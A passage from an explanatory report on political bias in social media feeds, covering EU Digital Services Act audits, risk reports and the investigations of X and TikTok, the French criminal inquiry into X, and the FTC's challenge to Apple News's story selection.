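The challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so X still has to carry out its plan while the case continues. If the court annulled the part about researchers, the Commission would lose its main precedent for enforcing Article 40. That would matter beyond X because the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had also broken the DSA's transparency rules, including those on researchers' access to data, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site.

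### Access in the United Kingdom and the United States

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers. Researchers will have no right to data under the Act until ministers make those regulations. The Act also limits the research to online safety, and it is uncertain whether a study of political balance in a feed would count.

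The United States has no general federal law on researchers' access to platform data. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2023. The bill would have required platforms to supply data for projects approved by the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. It did not pass before that Congress ended.

A disclosure law could also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to give researchers raw data on what users were shown might be more likely to survive a challenge, because the company would not have to describe or defend its policies, but that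 argument is largely untested.

American researchers therefore rely mainly on volunteers, artificial accounts, scraping and data that companies choose to share. Scraping carries a legal risk. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but small organisations that cannot afford a legal defence may still avoid such research.

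## What do independent auditors check, and against which standards?

Every very large platform and search engine in the EU must pay an independent firm to check each year whether it has obeyed the DSA. Auditors can see data and systems that outside researchers rarely reach, but reviews of their reports describe no test of whether a feed favours a political side. Under the main technical and ethical standards, companies should name affected groups, record their choices and test their systems, but the standards do not define how much skew is too much.

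### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced by Prighter, requires audits of all the duties discussed so far, from explaining ranking parameters to assessing systemic risks, and of any codes of conduct the platform has joined. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. It must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed audit rules, also requires access to staff, computer systems and test environments.

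With this access, an auditor could ask a platform to run the party-label swap test on its live ranking model. The auditor could also measure each party's exposure from internal records without the long approval process that vetted researchers face.

Auditors generally distinguish two levels of assurance. For "limited" assurance they do less work and report only that they found no sign of a breach. DSA audits must reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. For each duty, the auditor then chooses one of three conclusions:

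- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform used.
- Negative: the platform did not comply.

An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence for any of these must explain why.

A negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion reveals little about any particular duty. Google reports that its auditor, EY, found its five audited services compliant with 331 of 352 duties, or 94%. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 19 negative overall opinions among the 23 services in the second yearly round, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. X received no negative conclusion on any duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission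 had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, and their auditor gave no overall opinion.

If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report". The report must either set out how the platform will follow the recommendations or justify its refusal and describe any alternative measures. A negative opinion carries no fine. The Commission can use it as evidence but must establish a breach itself.

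### Whose definition of compliance?

Many DSA duties are vague, so auditors need criteria for judging whether a platform has met them. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors base these criteria on benchmarks the platform supplies. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for auditing Facebook copied the wording of the law and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Meta defines as within 72 hours. EY's agreement with Meta left the interpretation of ambiguous terms to Meta. Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way checks whether the company complies with its own reading of the law, not with the law itself.

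Audits can miss problems, as they did with the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, EY concluded that users could easily find and change their feed options. It did not object to the apps switching back to the profiled feed, which the Amsterdam District Court later ruled unlawful. The second round of reports appeared a few weeks after that ruling, and KPMG found that none of them reached a negative conclusion about any platform's recommender duties. KPMG did find that platforms still explained too little about how they weight their ranking parameters.

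### Four audit reports compared

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which EY audited, and TikTok, which KPMG audited. It covers three duties that depend on algorithms: giving users a choice of feed, not profiling minors for advertising, and not using sensitive data, such as political opinions, to target advertisements.

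| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of feed | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not confirm that the options worked throughout the period |
| Advertising to minors | Reported validating YouTube's age classification, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
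| Sensitive data in advertising | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

These methods could lead to different conclusions about the same platform. A button that changes nothing would pass Meta's test of feed options but fail YouTube's. But EY did not report how much YouTube's recommendations changed. The advertising checks do not cover indirect political targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "conservatives" might still reach them through a permitted interest that conservatives share.

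Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok did worse where its auditor, KPMG, admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms passed based on claims with little published support. This is worrying because an auditor can please a client by leaving out its doubts. But the comparison covers only four reports, and KPMG may have been more cautious than EY. The researchers read the public versions of the reports, and the confidential ones may describe better tests.

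### Have auditors tested for political skew?

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines what all nineteen first-round audit reports concluded about systemic risks, the part of the DSA under which a political skew would most naturally come up. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched each risk with a countermeasure. None of the reviews by Holznagel, Solarova and colleagues, or Albert mentions an auditor comparing how much exposure a feed gave different political parties.

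EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But EY warned in its report that algorithms "may introduce biases of the human programmer" and gave no assurance about how YouTube's algorithms were designed or how they operated. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Holznagel argues that such a warning is a reason to test an algorithm rather than exclude it from the audit.

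The rules allow auditors to be this cautious. They must analyse algorithmic systems but need to test them only if they have "reasonable doubts" about what the platform has told them or consider tests necessary. Holznagel thinks published research and open investigations should be enough to raise such doubts. In practice, open investigations have often led auditors to withhold a conclusion instead. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong, advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round reached no conclusions on the main risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the shopping site AliExpress.

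X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, came closest to addressing political skew. It ignored the industry advice and found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system contributes to systemic risks. Under its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves some borderline posts up but limits their spread. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to consider whether the policy could also create risks. One such risk would be mistakenly demoting one political side's posts more often than the other's, but FTI's criticism concerned X's paperwork and does not establish that this happened.

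X (2025) published a second report, covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. That period included Germany's federal election, when Global Witness found that X recommended a disproportionate amount of AfD content. The new auditor, BDO, withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X, according to Albert.

Companies are still publishing the third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) identifies four topics that run through the filings of twelve services, and political balance is not among them. The four are guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams.

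### Tests with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding sock-puppet audits to the existing checks. Their example tests the ban on profiling minors for advertising:

1. The auditor creates two sets of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, and gives both the same mix of interests, genders and EU locations.
2. Each account searches for and watches videos on its assigned interest, such as gaming or fitness.
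3. The accounts then use the platform for up to an hour a day, for example for 20 days.
4. The auditor counts the advertisements that match each account's interest. If minors do not see significantly fewer of them than adults, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors.

The last step is weaker than the rest. A test with too few accounts might miss a real difference and wrongly fail the platform. A platform that profiled minors half as much as adults could pass, although the law bans such profiling altogether. It would be better to compare the results with the number of matching advertisements that an account with no history would see by chance.

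To test for political skew, an auditor would vary the parties that simulated accounts follow instead of their age. But an auditor with full access can measure exposure more easily from the platform's own records, which cover millions of real users. Simulated accounts would then be most useful for checking those records. If the records show that new users in Germany saw four parties about equally, but new simulated accounts mostly see one of them, the auditor should ask why.

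Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users behave unrealistically and that each platform needs its own software. They also cite a study by Mosnar and colleagues, which two of them co-wrote, that found such audits hard to reproduce. They want these tests to supplement conventional audits, which can examine what a fake account can't reveal, such as staffing and complaint handling.

### What the standards require

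An auditor who wanted an independent benchmark for political bias could look at several technical and ethical standards.

The most detailed standard is IEEE 7003-2024, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. It sets out a process for dealing with bias throughout an algorithm's life. Developers identify who influences the system and whom it affects, check whether the data represent those people, assess the risks, and watch for changes after launch. They record this in a "bias profile". For a feed, the affected groups could include parties, their supporters and users who don't follow politics. The standard does not specify how much exposure each group should get.

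ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021 by two international standards bodies, is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It describes how people's assumptions, data and engineering decisions introduce bias into AI systems, and explains ways to measure that bias. An auditor could use one of these measures, equalized odds, to compare how often a platform wrongly demotes each side's posts. If the platform wrongly demotes 2% of side A's rule-abiding posts and 3% of side B's, the report helps the auditor calculate the gap of one percentage point, but not decide whether it is acceptable. The auditor would also have to check about 1,900 rule-abiding posts from each side for a gap that small to be statistically significant.

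The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, makes non-binding recommendations to governments. Its 2020 recommendation on algorithms calls for human rights impact assessments and regular testing. Its 2018 recommendation on media pluralism comes closer to political balance, asking governments to encourage platforms and search engines to assess how their algorithms affect the diversity of media that users see, and to improve that diversity. It sets no minimum level of diversity, and a feed could show many outlets that all support the same party.

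UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published voluntary guidelines for governing digital platforms in 2023. Under the guidelines, platforms should assess risks to human rights, including before elections, and be open about how they moderate and rank content.

The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation has more legal weight. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, it became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025, and the Commission treats it as a benchmark for whether platforms have done enough to reduce systemic risks. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that auditors cover the code for the first time in the third round of audits. They must measure the performance indicators agreed under the code and check that the platform's figures are accurate.

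The code's commitments on recommender systems include making reliable information more prominent and disinformation less prominent. They don't limit the difference in prominence between parties, and meeting them could widen that difference if one side shares more disinformation. The code binds only companies that sign it, and Twitter left its voluntary predecessor in 2023.

### Process or limit?

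None of these standards sets a measurable limit for political bias. The DSA audit rules allow for one, since auditors must state a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which a deviation would affect their conclusions, and may express it as a number. But an auditor who chose a threshold of, say, five percentage points would be inventing both the number and the rule it applies to, because the DSA does not require equal or proportional exposure for parties.

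The best argument for process standards is that they don't require the Commission or an accounting firm to decide how much attention each party deserves. Either would be making that political judgement if it chose a baseline, because each baseline favours different parties. A process standard instead requires the company to document its own choice, which parties, researchers and courts can then criticise.

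However, a platform can follow the process and still have a skewed feed. Suppose party A writes 50% of the political posts and gets 60% of the exposure. The company names the parties as affected groups, records that it uses predicted audience interest as its baseline, and tests the feed every month. Based on predicted interest, A's posts should get 59% of the exposure, so each test finds a gap of only one percentage point. An auditor checking the process would find no fault, although A's share of exposure is 10 points higher than its share of posts. If the same model both ranks the feed and supplies the baseline, a bias in the model would affect both figures, and the test would miss it.

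Meßmer and Degeling warned before the first audits that platforms could use them for "audit-washing", presenting an audit as proof of good conduct while neglecting their responsibilities. One safeguard would be to require auditors to publish each party's exposure against several baselines, without a pass mark. In this example, readers would see both the one-point gap and the 10-point gap. Parties would quote whichever figure suited them, but their arguments would be about published measurements.

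### Who pays the auditor

To protect auditors' independence, the DSA bars a firm from providing other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit, from auditing the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result. Platforms must also attach their agreements with the auditor to the audit report, which is how Holznagel learned that EY had left legal interpretation to Meta.

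These rules leave the main conflict of interest in place, because the platform still decides whom to hire next year. They also allow the same firm to audit a company's accounts and its DSA compliance. EY, the DSA auditor of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, has long audited the accounts of their parent companies, Alphabet and Meta. EY, KPMG and Deloitte together carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits.

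A company can change auditors after a critical report, as X did. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Unlike FTI, BDO was unwilling to judge whether X had met its risk duties. Albert sees the change as a possible sign of "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine. But X may have had other reasons, and changing auditors is legal and can even protect independence.

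Auditors sometimes report failures by companies they depend on for business. FTI also audits Pornhub, and Scott and Jahangir report that it has found the site non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after the first finding.

Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. If the Commission assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on platforms, X could not have replaced FTI. But public control is risky for audits of political bias, because governments have a stake in which parties a feed promotes. An auditor appointed by a public body would need protection from that body as well as from the platform.

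## Must platforms treat political skew as a risk to elections?

The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their ranking could harm elections or public debate, and to reduce any such risk. A lasting political skew could fall under that duty, but the law sets no limit on skew and does not require feeds to give parties equal or proportional exposure. Platforms' risk reports hardly discuss political skew. The Commission's investigations of X and TikTok touch on the question but have not settled it.

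### From a risk to a fine

Suppose a platform's own figures show that party A wrote 20% of the political posts in a country and received 30% of the exposure in new users' feeds. Under the text of the DSA published by the Council of the EU, the case could go through five steps:

1. The platform identifies the systemic risks its service creates, at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to affect those risks critically. Article 34 includes "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". It also includes effects on fundamental rights, such as media pluralism and non-discrimination. Party A's extra exposure could come under either heading.
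2. The platform assesses how severe and how likely each risk is, and how the design of its recommender system contributes. It must also consider its moderation, its advertising systems, manipulation by outsiders and conditions in particular countries. In this example it would have to find out whether A's lead came from, say, a high weight on replies or a network of fake accounts.
3. The platform adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures under Article 35. Testing and adapting the recommender system is one of the listed options. The platform must consider how each measure would affect fundamental rights.
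4. If the Commission believes the platform has done too little, it sends preliminary findings. The platform can see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material, and has at least 14 days to reply.
5. The Commission can then find a breach, impose a fine and require an action plan that includes an independent audit. The platform can challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

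The fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, according to a Commission announcement that IT-Online reproduced. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is a maximum of €1.2 billion. If the company then ignored the decision, the Commission could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million, for each day of delay.

These duties concern how a platform manages risk, so a platform can breach them even if no election is harmed, and a skewed feed alone does not prove a breach.

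### What the election guidelines recommend

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) set out measures for reducing risks to elections. Platforms should have these measures working between one and six months before an election period and keep them in place for at least a month afterwards.

The guidelines suggest that platforms let people choose and adjust what their feeds show, "with due regard to media diversity and pluralism". That phrase qualifies the choices users get. It does not clearly require platforms to balance the default feed, and it sets no target for how much each party should appear.

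Other recommendations would do more to reveal a skew. Platforms should regularly assess the effects of their recommender systems and let outsiders test these systems for risks, including risks from biases. They should also measure whether their countermeasures work, for example through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a feature. Twitter's 2022 study shows that a platform can measure parties' exposure this way.

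The guidelines come closest to requiring neutrality where they discuss moderation. During election periods, platforms should show that their moderation decisions "do not affect the equality of candidates" or disproportionately favour certain views. This covers removals and demotions for breaking a rule, but probably not ordinary ranking by predicted engagement.

Even for moderation, the meaning of equality is unclear. The guidelines also suggest making posts from accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation less prominent. If one candidate's accounts repeatedly spread disinformation far more often than a rival's, the first candidate could cite the guidelines to complain of the unequal result, and the platform could cite them to defend its even-handed rule.

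### Can a lasting skew be a systemic risk?

Democracy Reporting International accepts that the DSA imposes no explicit duty of political balance, but argues that a persistent skew could still be a systemic risk, especially if it affects users who have shown no political preference. In its view, the skew is a risk because it may polarise or radicalise people, or fragment society. Coordinated manipulation would make the risk worse.

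The wording of Article 34 supports much of this. A "foreseeable" effect need not have happened yet, and an effect can be negative even if nobody intended it. The article also lists the design of recommender systems first among the factors that platforms must examine.

The evidence for the harms that Democracy Reporting International names is weaker. In the 2023 experiment on X, the algorithmic feed made some policy opinions more conservative but had almost no effect on affective polarisation. To call this shift in opinion a harm, the Commission would have to argue that a company's ranking should not move voters in either direction, or that the ranking gave candidates unequal chances, since it could hardly object simply because the opinions were conservative. Democracy Reporting International also mentions a level electoral playing field, which seems a better basis for the argument, but the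 DSA does not supply a baseline for judging whether the field is level.

Quaritsch, in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, agrees that platforms have no duty to give candidates balanced reach. But researchers and campaigners reported uneven amplification of candidates in all three elections Quaritsch examined: Romania's in 2024, and Germany's and Poland's in 2025. Since Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in October 2025, a party that does badly in their rankings can no longer make up for it by buying extra reach there.

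The argument for a duty to assess skew is therefore stronger than the argument for a duty to remove it. A platform that has never measured how its feed treats different parties can hardly claim to have "diligently" assessed the risk to elections. If it finds a gap, whether it must act depends on the gap's size, cause and likely effects. A platform could reasonably leave a small gap alone if closing it would mean demoting popular lawful posts.

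### The objection that officials could shape lawful speech

Cook and Chan report that US officials have criticised the DSA as online censorship. That objection can apply to political skew even if no official orders anyone to demote a post. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of turnover for failing to reduce a harm that the law does not define may demote whatever it thinks the Commission dislikes. The Commission also writes the guidelines, chooses whom to investigate and decides on the fine.

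The law's record gives some support to this worry. Quaritsch notes that neither the DSA nor the guidelines contain workable benchmarks for judging whether an election measure is adequate. In *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, Albert (2024) argues that the Commission focused on TikTok even though the evidence pointed to failures on several platforms, and that this shows how political decisions can shape enforcement.

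The European Board for Digital Services (2026) addresses the objection in its second yearly report on systemic risks, writing that risks to civic discourse are "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial. It adds that civic discourse includes tolerating opposing views, including lawful statements that some people find controversial, and that platforms must take particular care when they act on this kind of risk. This limit is sensible but offers weak protection, because the Board also states that nothing in the report is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. A platform therefore could not safely rely on the report to avoid a fine.

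Not all of the Commission's cases are about getting platforms to show less political speech. Its open investigation of Facebook and Instagram covers the visibility of political content, which Meta had chosen to demote. Some civil society groups told the Board that such restrictions are themselves a risk, because freedom of expression on a large platform includes the ability to be seen.

The strength of the objection also depends on what the Commission asks for. It is far stronger against an order to reduce one party's exposure, because officials would be deciding how much attention a lawful party deserves. They would not have to judge any post if they only required platforms to measure and publish each party's exposure.

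### What the risk reports say about political exposure

Platforms have now published several rounds of risk reports. Liberties, a civil liberties group, and the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, reviewed the November 2025 reports on seven services. Their review, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), concludes that the companies mostly blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and treat their own ranking as a neutral tool that others misuse.

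An earlier guide, Liberties' *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, listed the uneven amplification of competing candidates among the risks to elections. The later review found that the companies' reports largely omitted this topic. No company published figures on how diverse users' feeds were or how much the ranking amplified civic content.

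The review graded each company on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". The table shows three of the four criteria, and no company scored above the middle grade, "limited", on any of them.

| Company | Analysis of its own design | Range of risks to public debate | Evidence that its measures work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak |
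| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak |

These grades are the judgements of two campaigning organisations, but others can easily check that the figures are missing. X did comparatively well because it acknowledged more clearly than the others that people may stop speaking out or see only one side. TikTok described its recommender system more clearly than most but disclosed no negative findings and no study of its effects.

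A more useful report on party A would give its share of posts (20%) and its share of exposure (30%), then describe what the platform tried and what happened. If giving replies less weight reduced A's share of exposure to 25%, readers would know that this had halved the gap. They could also ask how the change affected other parties and whether another measure would have worked better.

The Board's reports do not fill this gap. The two reports, published in November 2025 and July 2026, collect the risks that platforms and civil society groups have described, but do not judge which measures are good. The second describes ranking systems as "particularly relevant" to civic discourse, but its section on elections covers false information about voting, harassment of politicians, intimidation of voters and foreign interference, not feeds that give one party more exposure than another. The Board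 quotes a passage from X's 2025 report that attributes election risks to false information, voter intimidation and "hateful entities". That passage does not mention X's ranking.

Platforms have little incentive to publish measurements of political skew that could embarrass them. A company that reported a 10-point gap would give the Commission and its critics evidence against it, while one that discussed only fake accounts would look much like its competitors. Liberties and EPD want the Commission to develop common indicators, which would reduce this disadvantage because every company would have to report the same figures.

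### X's recommender system

The Commission's longest-running case on these questions is against X. It opened in December 2023 and has led to one fine, but the part on elections and recommender systems is unresolved. Quaritsch describes the election part as an inquiry into information manipulation and whether Community Notes effectively counter it.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission extended its investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X had by then switched its main feed to a ranking based on Grok, so the extended investigation covers both the current system and the older one.

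The Commission opened a separate investigation into the Grok features on X, prompted by sexualised images of real people. It is examining, in part, whether X submitted a risk report before adding those features. The same rule could matter for political skew, because replacing the model that ranks the main feed looks like a change that could critically affect the risks to elections. If so, X should have assessed those risks before making the change.

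In these announcements, the Commission has not accused X of favouring a party. It could most easily reach a decision by finding, as X's first auditor did, that X failed to assess the risk properly. That decision would establish that platforms must examine political skew, but not how much skew is acceptable.

### TikTok and the annulled Romanian election

The case against TikTok moved much faster at first. Călin Georgescu unexpectedly led the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Five days later the Commission asked TikTok for information, and on 5 December it ordered the company to preserve evidence. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December, and the Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 December.

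The court applied Romanian electoral law and relied partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. Its ruling therefore does not establish that TikTok broke the DSA. The Commission is investigating three matters:

- whether TikTok managed the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommender system;
- how it enforced its ban on political advertising, given evidence that influencers took money to promote a candidate;
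- whether it took enough account of Romania's language and circumstances.

Some of the evidence does concern exposure. Albert describes a Global Witness test in which TikTok's main feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Elena Lasconi, a rival candidate. But Albert considers it an open question how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from ordinary users' behaviour.

The case could depend on whether manipulation or real enthusiasm created Georgescu's lead in the feed, because the Commission is examining TikTok's recommender system mainly for manipulation. TikTok says it banned more than 26,000 accounts that belonged to a network. If such accounts created the lead, the Commission can ask why TikTok did not catch them sooner. If real enthusiasm created it, TikTok can reply that its system worked as designed. The skew might still be a risk under Democracy Reporting International's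 argument, but the Commission would need a broader theory of harm than the one it announced.

The campaign also blurred the line between genuine support and coordinated activity, since the volunteers who posted its material could be real supporters. Organisers used the messaging service Telegram to send the material to thousands of volunteers, with instructions to personalise it before posting so that platforms' filters would not treat it as spam. Telegram did not have the same risk duties because it lacked very large platform status.

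Quaritsch reviewed the election cases after the Commission had fined X. At that time, the proceedings against TikTok were still open, and the Commission had published no decision on elections or civic discourse. Such a decision would give platforms their first official benchmark for an adequate response.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

A newer preliminary finding against TikTok concerns mental health, but it matters here because the Commission objected to a pattern of lawful content. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced its feed's "rabbit hole effect". The more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that this repetition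 can harm people even if every video follows TikTok's rules.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts that this can happen. The company describes software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but does not say how much repetition the software allows. It rates "online engagement risks" as a single category, at medium-high before countermeasures and medium after.

TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals cannot show whether the software that spreads out similar videos works, because that software deals with videos TikTok allows. A platform would make the same mistake if it cited the number of fake accounts it had deleted as evidence that its feed treated political parties fairly.

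If the Commission confirms its view, platforms will find it harder to argue that a feed cannot create a systemic risk when every post in it follows the rules. They would have to study what their systems show people over time, and the same records could be used to check whether a new user who watches one party's video is then shown many more from that party.

The comparison is limited, however, because people broadly agree that a feed should not worsen a teenager's distress but disagree about how much exposure a party should get. Political speech also has stronger protection, as the Board emphasised. A rule interrupting a long run of videos about self-harm would be easier to defend than one interrupting a long run of speeches by a candidate the viewer supports.

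The finding is also provisional. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm the breach and impose a fine. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that the company called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate".

### The French criminal inquiry

French prosecutors have used criminal law instead. They opened an inquiry into X in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament, according to Morales (2026) in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*. The inquiry covers alleged bias in X's algorithm and the spread of illegal content. In February 2026, investigators searched X's French office and summoned Elon Musk for questioning in April.

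Musk did not appear. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges would take over the case (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. In France this step makes someone an official suspect and comes before any decision to hold a trial.

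The judges do not appear to have taken that step by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was then calling for it in a forthcoming book.

Criminal investigators can seize internal messages and question staff, so they may find proof of intent, which an audit of feeds cannot provide. But a criminal case is poorly suited to a skew that nobody planned, such as one caused by a party's posts attracting more replies. It also carries political risks, since an inquiry began with complaints from politicians about a platform whose owner publicly backs their opponents in other countries.

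## Can a company be penalised for a false claim of neutrality?

US consumer protection law lets a company rank news as it likes but forbids it from misleading customers about how it does so. A company that promised political neutrality and secretly favoured one side could therefore break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has raised this theory against Apple's news app and proposed applying it to AI systems. The FTC has not shown that either Apple or an AI company broke a specific promise of neutrality.

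### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and each word has its own test. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), sets out the test for deception, which has three parts:

- The company makes a representation, leaves something out or follows some other practice.
- This is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.
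- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does, such as which app to use.

The FTC does not have to prove that a claim fooled any particular customer, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) notes.

Suppose a news app advertises that its editors ignore an outlet's politics when they choose the top stories, but an internal rule keeps conservative outlets out. The advertisement is a representation that a reasonable person would believe. If a survey showed that many users would have chosen another app had they known about the rule, the claim would also be material. The FTC could win this case without deciding how many conservative stories the app ought to carry. If the app had no such rule, its advertisement would still be true even after a month with no conservative stories, because it only describes how the editors choose.

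A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. As Gilman (2026) explains in *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A political lean does not easily meet this test, because a reader who dislikes one news app can open another, and the harm of seeing too few headlines from one side is hard to value.

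The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can order the company to stop, and courts can fine a company that breaks the order.

### Counting Apple's top stories

On 11 February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones. The reports came from the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, which had recorded the top 20 stories every morning in January. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports that 440 of the 620 stories came from outlets rated left-leaning, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones.

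The MRC used ratings from AllSides, which combines the views of a politically mixed panel with surveys in which Americans rate articles without knowing the source. The 620 stories included 30 from the sports site The Athletic and 27 items from Apple itself, mostly links to its daily podcast, so some of the stories counted had little to do with politics. Senator Blackburn's office (2026) describes the 180 stories as coming from "centrist or unaffiliated" sources, which suggests that not all of those sources were rated centrist.

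Two of the ratings visibly affect the count, in which the *Wall Street Journal* and the Associated Press each had 54 stories. AllSides places the *Journal* in the centre, but Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects that the paper's opinion pages clearly lean right and feature heavily in the app. The MRC treats the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies papers of every political leaning, as left-leaning.

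| Classification | Left | Centre or unaffiliated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the MRC published it | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| *Wall Street Journal* moved to the right | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Associated Press also moved to the centre | 62% | 29% | 9% |

Even with both changes, left-leaning outlets have about seven times as many stories as right-leaning ones. *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) reports AllSides' own count over two weeks in October 2025, in which 54% of the app's "Top Stories" came from outlets on the left and none from outlets on the right. That supports the MRC's counting but not the ratings, because both counts use the same ones.

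The MRC has not said what share right-leaning outlets should have, but it later dismissed 2% as far too low. AllSides calls the news site RealClearPolitics balanced because it takes 32% of its articles from the left and 35% from the right. Both organisations therefore seem to have roughly equal shares in mind. Another baseline would be the stories available to Apple's editors. Apple says the app carries more than 3,000 publications, but neither count measured how much each side supplied.

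Even if right-leaning outlets supplied only 1% of the available stories, editors choosing without regard to the outlet would have taken about six of the 620 from the right, and a month with none would happen about once in 500 times. Apple's editors therefore almost certainly preferred some outlets to others. Their reasons could have been political, but they could also have been reporting quality, speed or Apple's relationships with particular publishers. AllSides did not investigate whether the lean was intentional.

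Personalisation is a poor explanation for the outlets missing from Apple News's Top Stories. Apple's editors choose these stories by hand, and AllSides reports that the section does not vary with a user's preferences. Several critics of the count object that Apple News is personalised, and AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) also blames the MRC's own methods for the skew.

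### Which promise did Apple break?

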